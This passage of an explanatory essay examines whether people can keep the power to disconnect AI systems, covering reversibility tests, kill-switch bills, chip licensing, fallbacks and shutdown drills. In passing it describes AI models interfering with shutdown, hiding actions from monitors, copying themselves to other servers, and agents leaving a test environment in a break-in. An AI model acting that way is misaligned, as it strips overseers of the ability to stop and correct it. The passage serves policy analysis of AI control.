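Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing whether people can still take the work back in practice, whatever right they have on paper. This test doesn't require knowing what the AI wants. Under it, people can delegate a great deal without losing control if they can revise the arrangement.

Ant's fraud screening passed this test during its trial, because the company still had its two older models. The Pentagon replaced Claude, but only with other AI models, which is little evidence of whether its staff could have gone back to working without AI. The Polish colonoscopy centres could switch off their AI at any time, but their doctors might not regain the skill they had before.

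The test has no agreed scale, and a single result can mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to switch back by some deadline doesn't prove that switching back is impossible. An organisation that succeeds now may fail later if conditions change. It might also be able to replace each of its AI systems separately but not all of them together.

### What would show the balance moving

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. The arguments about replaceable workers, automated monitoring and reversibility suggest other measures.

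| Measure | Sign that people's hold is weakening | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to replace an AI system or work without it | It grows, or nobody dares to try | Under a day for Fable 5's programmers, about seven months at the Pentagon |
| Workers that AI's infrastructure needs, and others able to replace them | The first number falls and the second doesn't | Nobody seems to have counted either |
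| Dangerous events that people detect without AI's help | The share falls | No general figure |
| Decisions and spending by AI without a person's approval | They grow, especially where mistakes are hard to undo | No agreed measure |
| Labour's share of national income | It falls for many years | About 60% in the United States for over a century |

Wages would be a poor substitute for the last measure, because they could hold steady even as the economy came to depend less on workers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which total wages never fall below their level before advanced AI, yet labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

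The labour share could also give a false alarm, because it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. It could miss a real change too, because national income statistics would barely move if AI replaced all of the few hundred people who run a large AI company's monitoring and access systems.

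## What would keep the ability to disconnect?

People can lose the ability to disconnect an AI because nobody has access to the off switch, or because the consequences of using it would be too severe. The proposals American lawmakers debated in 2026 mostly addressed access. Keeping the consequences tolerable takes backup systems and practice, which companies could arrange without a new law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

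Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would almost certainly not cover Ant's small fraud model.

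Each company would have to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents would include an AI interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator never intended. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage would also count.

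The bill would give officials no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It would therefore work best against a developer that can stop its model but refuses to. It would do little in the case Colgan and colleagues imagine, because the firm running the model would probably be too small for the bill to apply.

The fines are also weakest against the largest companies, where the most is at stake. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that. For Anthropic, which reportedly earns about $180 million a day, it would be 11% of revenue. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

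It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and that the break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Clearer wording in the bill would settle the question before it reached a court.

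At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it in the new House, which his party will control.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, expects officials to misuse the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. The June suspension gives some support to his worry about misuse. An order aimed at foreign nationals cut off everyone because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’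 under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

However, the government did that without a kill-switch law. H.R. 9917 would at least require a proportionate order, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. These protections are weak, though, because an order would stay in force while the company appealed. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

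### A Senate button and a California order

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed leaving the decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul's objection is weaker against the House bill, which has high thresholds.

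Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power. But Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes RAND's Michael Vermeer, who doubts that companies would have an incentive to use a switch even if it were trivial to build.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. In September 2026, he signed an order that did not require a kill switch but gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

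Their report recommends letting the state halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The federal bill instead requires an incident to have happened already, although its list of incidents includes some early signs of trouble.

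| Proposal | Who could decide on a stop | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When it chooses | One senator stopped a quick vote |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company fails to act | On evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Need a new state law |

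California's plan would also require companies to work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Independent testers would check regularly that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Companies would report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in lasted only three days.

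The panel accepts that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, which is the main gap in all three proposals. An American host of an open-weight model such as K3 would fall outside the House bill if it earned less than $500 million from the model. Officials would have to find each host and persuade or compel it separately.

### A licence for every chip

A hardware control could also reach those hosts, since K3 needs at least 32 H100s no matter who runs it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data center chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Backup generators would not get around this, because each chip would need the message as well as power.

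Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, the MIRI researchers who listed the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI, also want governments to track chips, monitor chip factories and watch what large data centers are computing. Licensing would depend on much of this monitoring. Each licence would cover a chip rather than a model, so officials would still have to find out which chips were running the dangerous model, or refuse licences for all of them.

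The length of the licence creates a trade-off. Suppose each chip asks for a new licence when half of the current one has run out:

| Length of licence | Longest a chip could run after a refusal | Longest failure of the licensing office that no chip would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |

A licence that had to be renewed every minute could stop an agent before it copied a model the size of K3 elsewhere, which takes about half an hour. But a one-minute fault at the licensing office would stop every AI service in the country. With a 30-day licence, the office could fail for two weeks without harm, but a refusal to renew might take effect far too late in an emergency.

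The licensing office would become a chokepoint. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that the United States can turn off, and Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about suspected back doors. Reber's argument is strong against a single office issuing short licences. If any of several offices could renew a licence, the system would be harder to disable, but all of them would have to agree to stop a chip.

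Chips already in use would need no licence. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would make up about 6% of the total after three years:

1 ÷ 2.6³ ≈ 0.06

So licences could soon cover most of the capacity needed to serve millions of people. They would do little about a few hidden copies, because the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could hold about 600,000 copies of K3.

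A less ambitious measure is to wire accelerators separately from ordinary servers. Cutting power to a whole building also stops the databases and websites inside, as banks and delivery companies in the Gulf found after the drone strikes in March. If the accelerators and servers had separate circuits, each with its own backup, staff could turn off the AI and leave the rest running. Vermeer calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", though he considers a worldwide one almost impossible. But separate wiring wouldn't help a payment company that needed the AI's answer unless it had another way to get one.

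### Paying for a fallback

When writing the rules under H.R. 9917, the Homeland Security Department would have to consider whether to require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and the risk that a stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses. Some businesses are already adding kill-switch-like terms to their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget, but the right to stop a system is not much use without a replacement.

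The cost of preparing one may explain why a company would hesitate. For the invented payment company, having an older model running saves $750,000 in a five-day stop. Suppose it costs $110,000 a year to keep that model up to date. The company also switches to it for one day every quarter as a drill, which costs $10,000 a time in lost earnings. The total is $150,000 a year, so the fallback pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a five-day stop is above

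150,000 ÷ 750,000 = 20%

Many managers would guess that the chance is lower and drop the older model. But the calculation leaves out the losses of merchants and shoppers, and the value of being able to act on a warning. Regulators therefore have a good reason to require fallbacks at chokepoints instead of leaving the choice to each firm.

Thierer's fear of misuse applies here too. A government that knows a shutdown will do little damage may order one for poor reasons, so limits on shutdown orders matter more when fallbacks exist.

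A second supplier can serve as the fallback if it has spare capacity and doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two suppliers each fail on 1% of days, independently, both fail on 0.01% of days. If half of each one's failures come from a cloud company they share, both fail on about 0.5% of days, or 50 times as often. A bank that buys two models hosted in the same data centers has much less protection than you would expect from its contracts.

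The House bill would also let officials reduce a model's capacity gradually, which would give customers time to switch. This would suit an accident, but it would also give time to an AI that was resisting, a risk Gruetzemacher warns of with step-by-step escalation. In that case, customers would need their fallbacks ready beforehand.

### What drills and failures show in other industries

Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and payment companies to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch to backup systems. They must also have a plan for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions. These rules would be a natural model for embedded AI. Firms generally don't publish their test results, though, so outsiders can't tell how often the backups fail.

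Knight Capital's trading failure in August 2012 shows why rehearsing a shutdown matters. Faulty software at the firm sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over $460 million. Staff had control of the machines but no practised way to stop the orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they made matters worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

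In December 2015, hackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them.

Drills should test judgement as well as routine. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. Their manual control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest a similar problem, since spotting a growth depends mostly on attention and judgement. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI on some days and compare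 their detection rates, though it would have to weigh the benefit of practice against any growths they missed.

### Keeping the AI away from its own switch

A drill can also show whether staff need an AI's help to disconnect it. If they have to ask it for a list of machines or a password, they have found the problem while it is still easy to fix.

Banning AI from all maintenance would mean losing valuable help like Claude's two-hour diagnosis at Anthropic. A narrower rule could cover only the few things a shutdown depends on: the list of running systems, the emergency passwords, the network and power controls, and the raw records people use to check on the AI. The AI could suggest changes to these, but a person would make them and keep a separate copy. The rule would slow some repairs, and companies would be tempted to relax it as the AI's suggestions kept being correct. Eran Kahana, a research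 fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

California's panel would go further and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the cap as a way to prevent catastrophic harm and a loss of human control. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Computing power would be easier to audit than the share of research Claude "leads", which Anthropic rates with its own models. A cap could push the work to places with looser rules, although OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California.
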